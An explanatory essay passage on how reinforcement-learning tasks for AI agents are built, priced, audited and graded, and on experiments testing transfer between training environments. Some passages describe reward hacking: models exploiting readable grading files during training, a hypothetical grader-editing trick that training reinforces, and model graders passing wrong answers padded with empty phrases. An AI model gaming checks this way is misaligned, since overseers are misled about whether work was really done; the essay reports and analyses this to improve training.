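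*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test on scanned financial records, allows a rough check of Mechanize's method. Per attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 stored about 150,000 tokens, reread a total of 2.31 million stored tokens, and produced 16,000 tokens of output, at a cost of $1.56. If the stored text is roughly as long as the transcript, Mechanize's method would give $2.25, which is too high but the right order of magnitude. The table applies the rest of the calculation to measured costs per attempt.

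| Source of the cost per attempt | One rollout | 64 rollouts | Five runs of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's forecast | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra in *Same Context, Different Agents* | $8.46 | $541 | $2,707 |
| Gemini 4 Argon in *TreasuryQA Bench* | $2.45 | $157 | $784 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in *TreasuryQA Bench* | $1.56 | $100 | $499 |
| GLM in *Same Context, Different Agents* | $0.055 | $3.52 | $18 |

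These costs come from tests of finished models at list prices, and they exclude the computing needed to update a model during training. Even so, Mechanize's total is plausible for an expensive model on long tasks and far too high for a cheap one. The assumption of five runs is the least certain, since a task is no longer useful for training once the model solves it most of the time.

The inference from computing costs to task prices is weaker than the arithmetic behind it, because expensive computing makes a bad task more wasteful but doesn't show that paying more gets a better one. The task prices of $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain heard about in early 2026 are in line with the $500 that Mechanize considered sensible for 2025, and mostly below the few thousand it predicted. Their interviews took place before the end of the year the prediction was for, so they can't show whether it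 was right.

### What makes work hard to simulate and grade

Some kinds of work are hard to turn into training tasks no matter how much the buyer pays. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily its solutions can be checked. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked. Task builders can add some of these properties in advance. For example, the volunteer who wrote two tests for the spreadsheet bug made every later attempt to fix it quick to check.

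Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that models have gone on to solve them. As he acknowledges, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. His evidence therefore includes few hard-to-check benchmarks, and his "law" is better read as a rule of thumb.

Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, thinks a domain must be "grindable" as well as easy to check if models are to improve at it quickly. In a grindable domain, many copies of a model can attempt the same task in parallel, in a simulator that always starts from the same state and responds in the same way. Anyone can verify that an agent ordered the right item from a website, yet he finds that models have improved much more slowly at using computers than at coding. He also gives other possible reasons for this gap, including a shortage of suitable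 pre-training data.

Real work falls short of these conditions in several ways. The first is that there is no agreed standard for good work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same unit tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Experienced engineers may disagree about which solutions are better. Developers often have professionals write a rubric for such cases, but a model trained on the rubric learns the preferences of whoever wrote it.

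Checking can also be slow or expensive. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. At $100 an hour, an expert who spent 30 minutes reviewing each of 64 rollouts would cost $3,200 per task, more than Mechanize's estimate of the compute cost over the task's whole life. A model can review them for much less, but the model in training could learn to fool it.

Often somebody knows the necessary information but hasn't written it down. If a builder writes the billing colleague's workaround into the instruction, the spreadsheet task becomes solvable, but the model no longer has to find the workaround out. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy lists work that combines context, real-world knowledge and common sense among the kinds where progress lags. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a sales catalogue, offers tasks with missing or conflicting information in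 which the model should ask a question before it acts. Such tasks also need a person or a program to answer the question.

The difficulty of simulating other people is central to Understanding AI's sim-to-real argument. A robot can learn to walk in a simulator because the floor stays still, but hammering a nail involves forces between hand and hammer that are hard to model accurately. The essay compares programming and formal mathematics to walking, because exact rules determine what a program does or whether a proof is valid. It argues that most office work is more like hammering, because it depends on how other people respond.

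The comparison is useful, although it makes programming look simpler than it is. Python's rules are exact, but a customer's request may be one vague sentence about invoices. Results on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, also challenge the essay's argument, because the best score rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in a year. The essay's explanation is that GDPval gives the model documents and asks for another document, so nobody has to react to anything.

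Companies are trying to simulate the reactions too. According to WOWO's summary of a report in The Atlantic, the data company Turing has invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, with salaries, performance reviews, workplace disputes and gossip. Another simulation contains more than 100 fictional documents for a wrongful-death lawsuit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports on a start-up that builds simulated jobs. The documents in such a simulation can stay fixed, but a simulated manager has to respond to bad news, and there are no set rules for checking the response.

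Some situations can't be restored after an attempt. Dwarkesh Patel points out that a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a repository, but they can't each run the same election campaign or found the same business. The result may also arrive months later, and no one can repeat the attempt to find out which action mattered. Long software tasks have a milder version of this problem. Wang and colleagues had no general way to save and resume a live session, so a service interruption could make an attempt fail for reasons unrelated to the model's decisions.

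Many of the most useful records are confidential. Constantin (2026) reports that one supplier, micro1, plans to spend $1bn on company data in 12 months. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their private code. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* describes a set of 88 problems that draws on anonymised data from private transactions. Anonymising such records makes them usable, but may remove the relationships that explain why people made a particular decision.

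Finally, long tasks take up a lot of computing power. The runs that Wang and colleagues describe last for hours. Because GRPO compares all the attempts in a group, one slow attempt can delay training on the rest. If the task itself involves training a model, as much AI research does, each attempt also needs computing power for that training.

### Can models build the simulations?

A common reply is that models will soon build the tasks themselves. Dwarkesh Patel accepts this for computer use. He expects rapid progress once models can write faithful copies of common applications, and making the copies would also be good coding practice. Mechanize proposed a similar idea, "replication training", in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). A model rebuilds existing software from a detailed specification, and the grader checks whether the two versions behave identically.

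Exact replication is appealing because it could supply tasks at scale. Barnett and colleagues estimated that RL on the scale of pre-training would need tasks equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous human work. At eight hours per task, that is about 11 million tasks, which would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion at the prices Barber and Denain heard. Barnett and colleagues conceded that exact replication is somewhat artificial and that good tests for it take substantial effort to write.

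Automation is already useful for making coding tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench used a model to write installation instructions, then ran the tests to confirm that each task worked. It kept 21,336 tasks from about 450,000 pull requests, rejecting more than 95% of the candidates but needing little human labour for each. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) describes an automated pipeline for command-line work. *SWE-Universe* aimed to produce millions of coding environments, and training on its tasks raised a Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual from about 32% to 42%.

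All of these methods start from an existing reference, such as a repository with tests or an original application that a program can compare with its copy screen by screen. For the colleague in billing, the only reference is records of how real colleagues behaved, which companies usually keep private. Automatic construction would also increase the number of tasks to inspect, and inspection was already the bottleneck.

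The other reply is that developers needn't simulate everything, because skills learned in one environment will carry over to others. Chetan Rane, head of product development for RL environments at Scale AI, said in Kantrowitz (2026), *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that there is some generalisation but with "fundamental limitations". Scale AI would sell fewer environments if those limitations didn't exist, so the controlled experiments are a better guide.

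### A research problem, converted step by step

Suppose a research team regularly trains a language model, and a colleague asks an engineer to "find out why this training run got worse". A builder wants to turn this request into a training task.

A task builder needs a known answer to grade against, but the cause of a real decline in a training run may never be found. So she takes a healthy run and adds a bug. When training resumes after an interruption, the program that supplies the text now goes back to the start of a file, and the model sees the same text twice. This ensures that the task has a solution, but it also means the decline has exactly one cause, while a real run can get worse for two reasons at once, or by chance.

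The builder then has to put a number on "worse", and writes in the instruction that the loss on held-out text, which measures how badly the model predicts that text, ended at 2.41 instead of 2.33. This settles two questions the engineer would have had to judge: whether the difference was more than the usual variation between runs, and whether the loss was the right measure.

Next she copies the code, settings and logs into a container and replaces the company's private text with public data. She doesn't copy the team's chat messages, including one from a colleague who mentioned that some machines had restarted on Saturday night. She could add that message as a file, but the model would then practise finding a file, whereas the engineer's skill was in thinking to ask about the machines.

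The original run used 512 chips for five days, or about 61,000 chip-hours. Repeating it once in each of 64 rollouts would take about 3.9 million chip-hours. The task builder shrinks the experiment's model until it trains in 20 minutes on one chip, so 64 repeats take about 21 chip-hours. The smaller run excludes faults that appear only on hundreds of machines or after several days. The language model attempting the task also never has to decide whether an experiment is worth the compute. Whether practice on small runs prepares a model for large ones would need to be tested experimentally.

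The first version of her grader checks whether the model has identified which of 40 recent code changes caused the decline. A random guess is right 2.5% of the time, which meets the minimum pass rate that interviewees wanted. If the model guessed in all 64 rollouts of a group, there would be an 80% chance of at least one correct answer. The task would seem to be usefully difficult while rewarding luck.

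She therefore asks for a repair instead. The grader retrains the small model with the repaired code and passes the attempt if the loss comes within 0.01 of the healthy run. But a model could pass by changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, without fixing the fault. She adds a test that checks that no text repeats, so the grader now accepts only repairs that fix the fault she planted. It does not check the explanation the colleague originally wanted.

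To prevent cheating, she deletes later commits and blocks the internet. This also removes two sources that an engineer would normally consult.

In a trial, all 64 attempts at a task fail. A second person solves it without seeing the answer, so the task's builder knows that it is possible. She adds a hint to see what happens when training resumes. The pass rate rises to 5%, but the hint removes most of the search that the task required. If the rate had risen above 70%, she might have discarded the task as too easy. At $100 an hour, the usual price of a task would pay for 2 to 20 hours of her work.

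## What audits of existing tasks show

Researchers now use tens of thousands of tasks for RL, more than a builder who spends a day on each can supply, so most public training tasks come from automated pipelines. The makers usually release the tasks and often report how many they discarded, so these collections are much easier to inspect than the private tasks that AI companies buy.

### Mining finished changes

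*SWE-rebench*, from the cloud company Nebius, automates the method behind SWE-bench. It started with 450,000 pull requests and kept about 153,400 that had been merged, resolved a single issue, changed 1 to 15 files, and added or modified tests. For each of these candidates, the pipeline tried up to three sets of model-written installation instructions and, as in SWE-bench, ran the tests before and after the human fix. This left 21,336 tasks, or 14% of the candidates.

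Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, extended the pipeline to 20 programming languages and started from a far larger pool.

| Requirement added at each step | Pull requests left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | – |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Is linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| Comes from a repository with enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 | 72% |
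| Installs, and at least one test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 | 7% |
| Has a clear enough issue text | 32,079 | 78% |

One pull request in 920 became a task. Most of the others were rejected because they lacked an issue to serve as the instruction or a test to serve as the grader, not because they were faulty. To recover some of them, Badertdinov and colleagues had a model write instructions from the pull requests' descriptions and code, which yielded more than 120,000 further tasks. A model that has seen the fix may reveal it in the instruction, so they also filtered out tasks where they suspected this.

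Badertdinov and colleagues tested the clarity check in the last row on issues that human annotators had already rated. With the prompt they chose, one model caught only about 10% of the underspecified issues, although 83% of those it flagged were underspecified. The pipeline should catch more, because it drops an issue if any of three models objects, but many vague instructions probably remain.

### Breaking code that works

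Bug injection reverses the order of work by getting the repository running before creating the tasks. In *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), this let one installation serve hundreds of tasks. An agent installed each repository, and a person checked that more than 80% of the existing tests passed. The pipeline then changed the code in many different ways, reran the tests, and kept any change that broke at least one of them. The solution to each task was to undo the change. A model wrote the bug report from the change, one broken test and the test output.

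| How the pipeline makes a bug | Candidates that break a test | Tasks produced |
|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 |
| A program alters the code at random, for example by removing a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 |
| The pipeline combines bugs that already work | 96.9% | 10,092 |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 |

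At these yields, the pipeline would have needed about 100,000 candidates to produce its 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories. A candidate failed if no existing test covered the changed code, or if the change didn't introduce a bug. The second outcome is common when a model rewrites a function, because the model isn't asked to introduce one. The pipeline also discarded changes that made the tests run for more than two minutes.

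The collection cost $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. That is less than 3 cents a task, compared with the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, although the money covered bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks. One drawback of making tasks this cheaply is that the tests that detect the bug are the repository's own, so the agent can read and run them while it works, whereas SWE-bench hides the tests that decide the score.

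### Generating whole projects

*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) describes SWE-Playground, a pipeline that creates tasks without using existing repositories. A model proposes a project and divides it into phases, modules and tasks, with each task about the size of one pull request. It also writes a checklist of what the tests should cover. One agent sets up empty files and functions, another writes the tests, and a third writes the code. If the code fails the tests, at least one of the two is wrong, so each serves as a check on the other. This check can't catch an error if both agents misread the task in the same way, which is a real risk when similar models write the tests and the code.

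The researchers told the test-writing agent to be as strict as possible. They then had to let the coding agent read the tests, because it otherwise had little chance of matching every detail. To prevent cheating, the pipeline restores the original tests before grading. The researchers collected 704 recorded sessions from 28 projects. In 213 of these sessions an agent repaired an injected bug, and in 183 it wrote a test to expose one. In another 28 sessions, an agent rebuilt a whole library. The pipeline kept these without running the tests, since an agent could rarely pass them all in one session.

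The project prompt excludes graphical interfaces, subjective requirements, documentation and deployment, and it requires exact input and output formats. The pipeline can therefore produce any number of parsers or small databases, but by design it never produces a request that needs interpretation.

### Getting the software to run

Both mining pipelines lost most of their remaining candidates when the software had to run. A project may need a particular version of a language, dozens of libraries and some system packages, and its documentation may omit some of them. *SWE-rebench* found working instructions for at least one task in 31% of repositories. Its successor used an agent that could read error messages and retry, but succeeded in only about 20% of repositories, probably because it covered many more languages.

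Much of this loss comes from limited effort. Badertdinov and colleagues took 103 repositories for which people had already written correct set-up instructions and had several systems try to set up each one ten times. A fixed sequence of model calls succeeded in 12% of attempts and set up only 16% of the repositories at least once. The best agent succeeded in 27% of attempts and set up 63% of the repositories at least once. For the published collection, they made one attempt per repository to save computing, so many rejected repositories could still become tasks.

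Some repositories are much harder to set up. *PIPER* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier system, an agent running GPT-4o, set up only 22 of 329 difficult Python repositories. Of the set-up scripts GPT-4o wrote for 40 repositories, 25% left out libraries that the code used but the configuration files didn't list. Another problem, found in 22.5%, was leaving out optional packages needed for development, such as testing tools, and 7.5% had version conflicts. Newer models should do better, but they face the same incomplete configuration files.

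The bottleneck also affects which software models are trained on. Pipelines favor projects that install easily, and the one by Badertdinov and colleagues handles only projects that fit in a single container. A billing system that depends on an external database and three other services would not qualify, however good its code and tests were.

### Tests that reject correct work

A task can install correctly and still have an unfair grader. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had re-examined, even though three experts had already checked each of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

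In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular fix. One issue is a request to add Python's type hints to the output of a tool that diagrams code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the instruction left out. One pull request to a mathematics library fixed three faults in the same function, but the task quotes only one of the three reports, and the tests cover all three faults. A further 5.1% had other defects.

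The 59.4% applies only to the sample OpenAI audited, which consisted of problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are one reason a model fails, so this selection favors flawed problems. If the 362 problems outside the sample were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because tests that are too lenient let wrong solutions pass, which keeps those problems out of the sample. *SWE-ABS* found many wrong patches that the benchmark's tests had let through.

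Unfair tests can also go unnoticed when a model passes them because it has seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a published version of the software.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose designers had added explicit requirements and interface descriptions to reduce this kind of unfairness. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 (27.4% of the benchmark)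 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 (34.1%) broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the total could be higher.

The engineers also chose overly lenient tests as the main defect more often than the agents did, in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks compared with 4.1%. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score only 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must come from broken tasks, passed through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

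OpenAI has an interest in these findings, since they excuse some of its own models' failures. But the lenient tests also cast doubt on some of the models' successes, and anyone can check the examples. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is also convincing. Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm a fix they have already chosen, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. The pipeline keeps the tests and the original complaint but loses the discussion that connected them.

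### Defects in training collections

Having six engineers review each of 21,336 training tasks would be too expensive, so *SWE-rebench* instead fine-tuned a model to predict the judgments that human annotators had made about SWE-bench. On 413 held-out examples, the model matched the annotators on whether the tests were fair 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. On whether the issue was clear, it matched them 79% of the time, compared with 80% for the same baseline. The model's labels are therefore a poor substitute for human review.

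For the successor, Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven models three times each on 300 tasks and studied the failures. Some tests expected names that the task didn't state, as in OpenAI's audit, and some instructions relied on web pages the agent might not be able to open. In other cases a model fixed the reported bug but broke unrelated tests, which doesn't always mean the task is defective, because the fix may have damaged something else. They also used a model to label possible defects across the whole collection, but did not test whether removing the labelled tasks improves training.

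Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026) brings 23 collections, about 365,000 tasks in total, into a common format. The company, which sells training infrastructure, ran two simple checks on several of the collections. The reference fix must pass the tests, and a run with no edits must fail them.

| Collection | Tasks before checks | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |
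| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |

The low figure for SWE-rebench V2 partly reflects Prime Intellect's decision to drop entire programming languages when their environments were broken on a large scale, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the tasks are individually defective. Still, the original pipeline had run every task successfully, which shows that a task that passes once on its maker's machines may still fail elsewhere or later. Some tests depend on the network or on timing, some expected outputs had changed, and a few tasks counted as solved before anyone had edited the code.

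Prime Intellect also found grading material where an agent could read it. R2E-Gym's containers include the tests, and Multi-SWE's include the grading scripts. The company now withholds such files until scoring, after seeing models exploit the grader in its own training runs. Neither of its checks can detect the unfair tests that OpenAI described, because the reference fix always passes tests that its own author wrote. The `get_annotation` problem would therefore count as valid.

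### What grading errors do to training

Graders make two kinds of error: they pass work that is wrong and they fail work that is right. Suppose a model truly succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the grader passes 70% of those successes and 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are real successes, and 35 of them pass. Of the 950 failures, 47.5 pass on average. The share of rewarded attempts that are real successes is

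35 / (35 + 47.5) = 42%

so most of the rewards go to failed work, even though the grader rejects 95% of it. The next table keeps the same grader and changes only the model's true rate of success.

| True success rate | Attempts that pass | Real successes among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 12% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 42% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 78% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 93% |

The damage is greatest on hard tasks, which builders most want to supply. An impossible task would appear to have a 5% pass rate, above the 2–3% that Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for.

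Even so, training on these rewards can work, because RL depends on how an attempt scores compared with the others. With a true success rate of 5%, the average score is 0.0825. Real successes average 0.70 and failures 0.05, so on balance the update still favors real successes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this case for GRPO. They define

J = (share of successes that pass) − (share of failures that pass)

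and show that the model improves when J is above zero, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is below. In the example J is 0.65, and their formula implies that learning starts at about half the speed it would have with a perfect grader. When they trained a small model on Python problems with artificial errors, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

Their theory also predicts that a noisy grader only delays learning, so that the model eventually becomes as good as it would have with clean rewards, but real training runs stop well before that point. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems and sometimes reversed all the scores in a group. Reversing 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about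 two, although the margins of error allow for larger losses. At 40%, where J is still 0.2, performance dropped substantially.

The model could tolerate so many reversals because they were random. If a fifth of the groups push it in the wrong direction, the other four-fifths outweigh them, leaving about 60% of the original push. Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh each time the model was given a problem, whereas a test that requires the name `get_annotation` makes the same error every time.

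The study's most realistic comparison replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass them. The model being trained scored 0.487 before training. Its best score after training was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader. Training with the smaller grader therefore produced just over half the improvement that real tests did. Each grader model was used in only one training run, and the two differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as the number.

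The kind of error matters because, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes explicit, J captures the effect of errors only if the errors depend solely on whether the work is right. Suppose that all 47.5 false passes in the example come from a single trick, such as editing a file that the grader reads, and that the trick always works. The trick then scores 1 every time, while an honest success scores 0.70 on average, so training reinforces the trick more strongly than real success. As the model uses the trick more often, the share of failures that pass rises from 5% toward 100%, and once it exceeds 70%, J is negative, even though the grader hasn't changed.

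*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites cases where model-based graders accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers when given empty phrases like "Let's solve it step by step". It also cites checkers that rejected up to 38% of correct answers, for example by treating 12/36 as different from 1/3. A grader with the highest of both error rates would have a J slightly below zero.

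Failing correct solutions harms training in a different way. If no attempt at the diagram problem uses the name `get_annotation`, all the scores are zero, so the model learns nothing and the compute is wasted. If one attempt in 64 does use it, training rewards only that attempt and penalizes correct solutions with other names as much as broken ones. Over many such tasks, a model would learn to guess or remember what the original programmer did. This could raise its score on other tasks mined from public repositories without making it better at working on a company's private code.

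### Sound tasks that don't resemble work

Fixing all of these defects would not make the tasks realistic. Li and colleagues conclude in their survey of training environments that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that researchers have done much less to measure diversity, complexity and realism.

Each available comparison covers only one property. Yang and colleagues trained a model to rate difficulty from 1 to 9, and their injected bugs received average ratings between 5.27 and 5.72, close to SWE-bench's 5.01. But the median injected bug changes only 5 lines, compared with 34 for the median fix in SWE-rebench V2. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) compares types of bug, and trains a model on reversed real fixes so that the model injects bugs that follow patterns from actual projects. Even with more realistic bugs, the tasks still lack colleagues, deadlines and half-explained requests.

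Filtering widens the difference because it removes vague requests, changes that nobody wrote a test for, and systems that need several services to run. The spreadsheet bug from the opening example would pass every audit described here, because its report is clear, its two tests are fair and its fix works. An auditor who compared the tests with the instruction would have no reason to ask about the billing department. To find out whether that omission matters, researchers would have to train a model on such tasks and then test it on something else.

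## Experiments that train in one environment and test in others

Researchers ran many such experiments in 2025 and 2026, mostly with simulated shopping, household chores and puzzles instead of office work. These small environments need few resources to run, so a team can train the same model in several of them, one at a time, and measure how training in each affects its scores in the others. The scores come from automatic graders, so they don't measure whether people would accept the work.

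### Five small worlds

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5 in five environments. In WebShop, the model looks for a product in a simulated online shop. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine, and in TextCraft it makes items as a player would in Minecraft. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, and in BabyAI the model has to find and move objects in a grid of rooms. The table gives the 7B model's scores, averaged over eight attempts at each test task.

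| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
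| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

After training in ALFWorld, the 7B model gained 65.4 points there and an average of 3.1 points in the other four environments. Averaged over all five training environments, it gained 41 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 in the others. The 3B model gained 51 and 3.3. Fifteen of the 7B model's 20 scores in unseen environments rose, but most of the improvement was in BabyAI. Training in any of the other four environments raised the BabyAI score, by 10.6 points on average, while the remaining 16 scores rose by an average of only 1.7.

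Training in SearchQA produced the largest gain, raising the model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, because both environments require searching. Before training, the model pasted the whole shopping request into WebShop's search box and got irrelevant products. Afterward, it searched for the key details and picked the useful information out of the results. Transfer to ALFWorld was much harder. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, which gives a model that hasn't trained there no hint about what to try instead.

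Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and WebShop doesn't, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model had come to depend on the list. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The 7B model's drop was not limited to one run, though. Further training in BabyAI also lowered the WebShop scores of models already trained in TextCraft or ALFWorld, by 15 and 9 points respectively.

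### Harder tasks and further training

Changing the difficulty of the tasks mattered much less than changing the environment. Xi and colleagues split the tasks in each environment into easy and hard by how often the 7B model solved them before training. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the model's score on hard WebShop tasks from 17.4 to 77.5. On average across the five environments, training on easy tasks raised scores on hard tasks by 40 points, compared with 45 for training on hard tasks.

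Many of the hard tasks may have been hard only because the untrained model didn't know how the environment worked, which it could learn just as well from easy tasks. In SearchQA, where the questions themselves are difficult, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard tasks only from 10.4 to 21.1. Even so, the result is encouraging for builders who have to set aside tasks the current model never solves. Xi and colleagues also recommend training on easy tasks first, then hard ones, although this order gave the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

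They then trained the 7B model in one environment followed by another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The later training lowered the score in the earlier environment by an average of 2 points. When a model trained in WebShop was then trained in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3, and it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only there.

Xi and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that sequential training generally matches or beats separate training. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the model scored lower in the second environment than one trained only there. The worst case was training on ALFWorld and then BabyAI, which led to a score of 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 after training on BabyAI alone. Training on a random mixture of all five environments produced final scores similar to those from training on them in turn.

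A model trained in several environments can therefore become nearly as good as a specialist in each of them, but it does only slightly better in unseen environments than a model trained in one. The published scores for the 20 pairs give an average gain of 3.8 points in unseen environments, compared with 3.4 after training in one.

### What makes an environment worth training in

Liu and colleagues at Meta ran a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, repeating each training run with three random seeds. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a text simulation of a school-level science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target without getting it stuck).

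The untrained model scored almost nothing in WebShop and SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. They gave one a short round of RL in WebShop and trained the other on recorded sessions from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a stage they call mid-training. The table shows the effect of further RL on the mid-trained model and lists the environment properties they considered important.

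| RL environment | Gain there, in points | Average change in the other three | Characters in an average state | Steps in an average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

All 12 scores in the other environments fell. The results may differ from those of Xi and colleagues partly because the two teams measured different things. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) separates whether training damages existing abilities from whether it adds new ones. Liu and colleagues had already trained their models in some of the test environments, so the models had skills to lose. But forgetting was also worse in their experiment. Llama's WebShop success fell from 34.4% to 15.0% after training on Sokoban, whereas Qwen lost less than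 2 points there after training in any second environment. Llama had trained in WebShop for only 20 steps, which may have made the skill easier to lose.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training in an environment preserves other abilities better if the environment's states contain a lot of information and its tasks require long plans. Realism mattered less than these two properties. ALFWorld is far more similar to SciWorld than the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban is, but the mid-trained model's success rate on SciWorld fell from 18% to 10% after training on ALFWorld and to 13% after training on Sokoban.

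This advantage is fragile. ALFWorld training had also changed the model more, so Liu and colleagues trained longer on Sokoban until the gain there was larger than ALFWorld's. SciWorld success then fell to 9.7%. Sokoban training still did less harm than ALFWorld training on average, with a loss of 4.7 points across its three unseen environments. Another table in the paper gives the WebShop score after ALFWorld training as 17.8% instead of 30.5%, which would make ALFWorld look worse but leave the ranking unchanged.

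The measure of "planning complexity" is also questionable, because it may mostly reflect how often the model failed beforehand. Each attempt could last up to 50 steps, and every failure counted as 50. If the mid-trained model succeeded about as often as in the main tests, failures alone contributed about 43 of the average 44 steps in Sokoban and 39 of the average 42 in ALFWorld.

With only four environments, it is easy to find a property that seems to explain the results. Four things can be ranked in 24 ways, so a researcher who tried 12 unrelated properties would have a 40% chance of finding at least one that matched the ranking exactly. Neither of the two chosen properties matches it by itself. Liu and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as "indicative rather than conclusive". It is still a counterexample to the idea that a more realistic setting always transfers better, although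 ALFWorld is realistic only in that its text describes household things such as fridges and apples.

### Adding irrelevant detail

An experiment that changes one property without changing the task is more informative than a ranking. Liu and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into about half of the training attempts but kept the goal, available actions and rewards the same. For example, an ALFWorld description might mention that a wall is blue or that a monitor is showing a shopping page.

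For the mid-trained model, total success in unseen environments was 6% to 33% higher than after ordinary RL. For the other starting model, the paper reports increases of 33% to 43%, but the increases calculated from its success rates are 20% to 30%. The average gain was about 1 to 5 percentage points per unseen environment. The best single result came from the model trained in WebShop, whose success in ALFWorld rose from 17.0% to 25.8%. This was the only one of 15 unseen scores that ended above its level before RL, so the added text generally reduced the damage from RL but did not produce transfer.

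Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that richer states help. However, the added text made the states more varied as well as longer, and variety alone might explain the benefit, as with random textures in robot simulators. Adding the same irrelevant sentence every time would help separate the two explanations.

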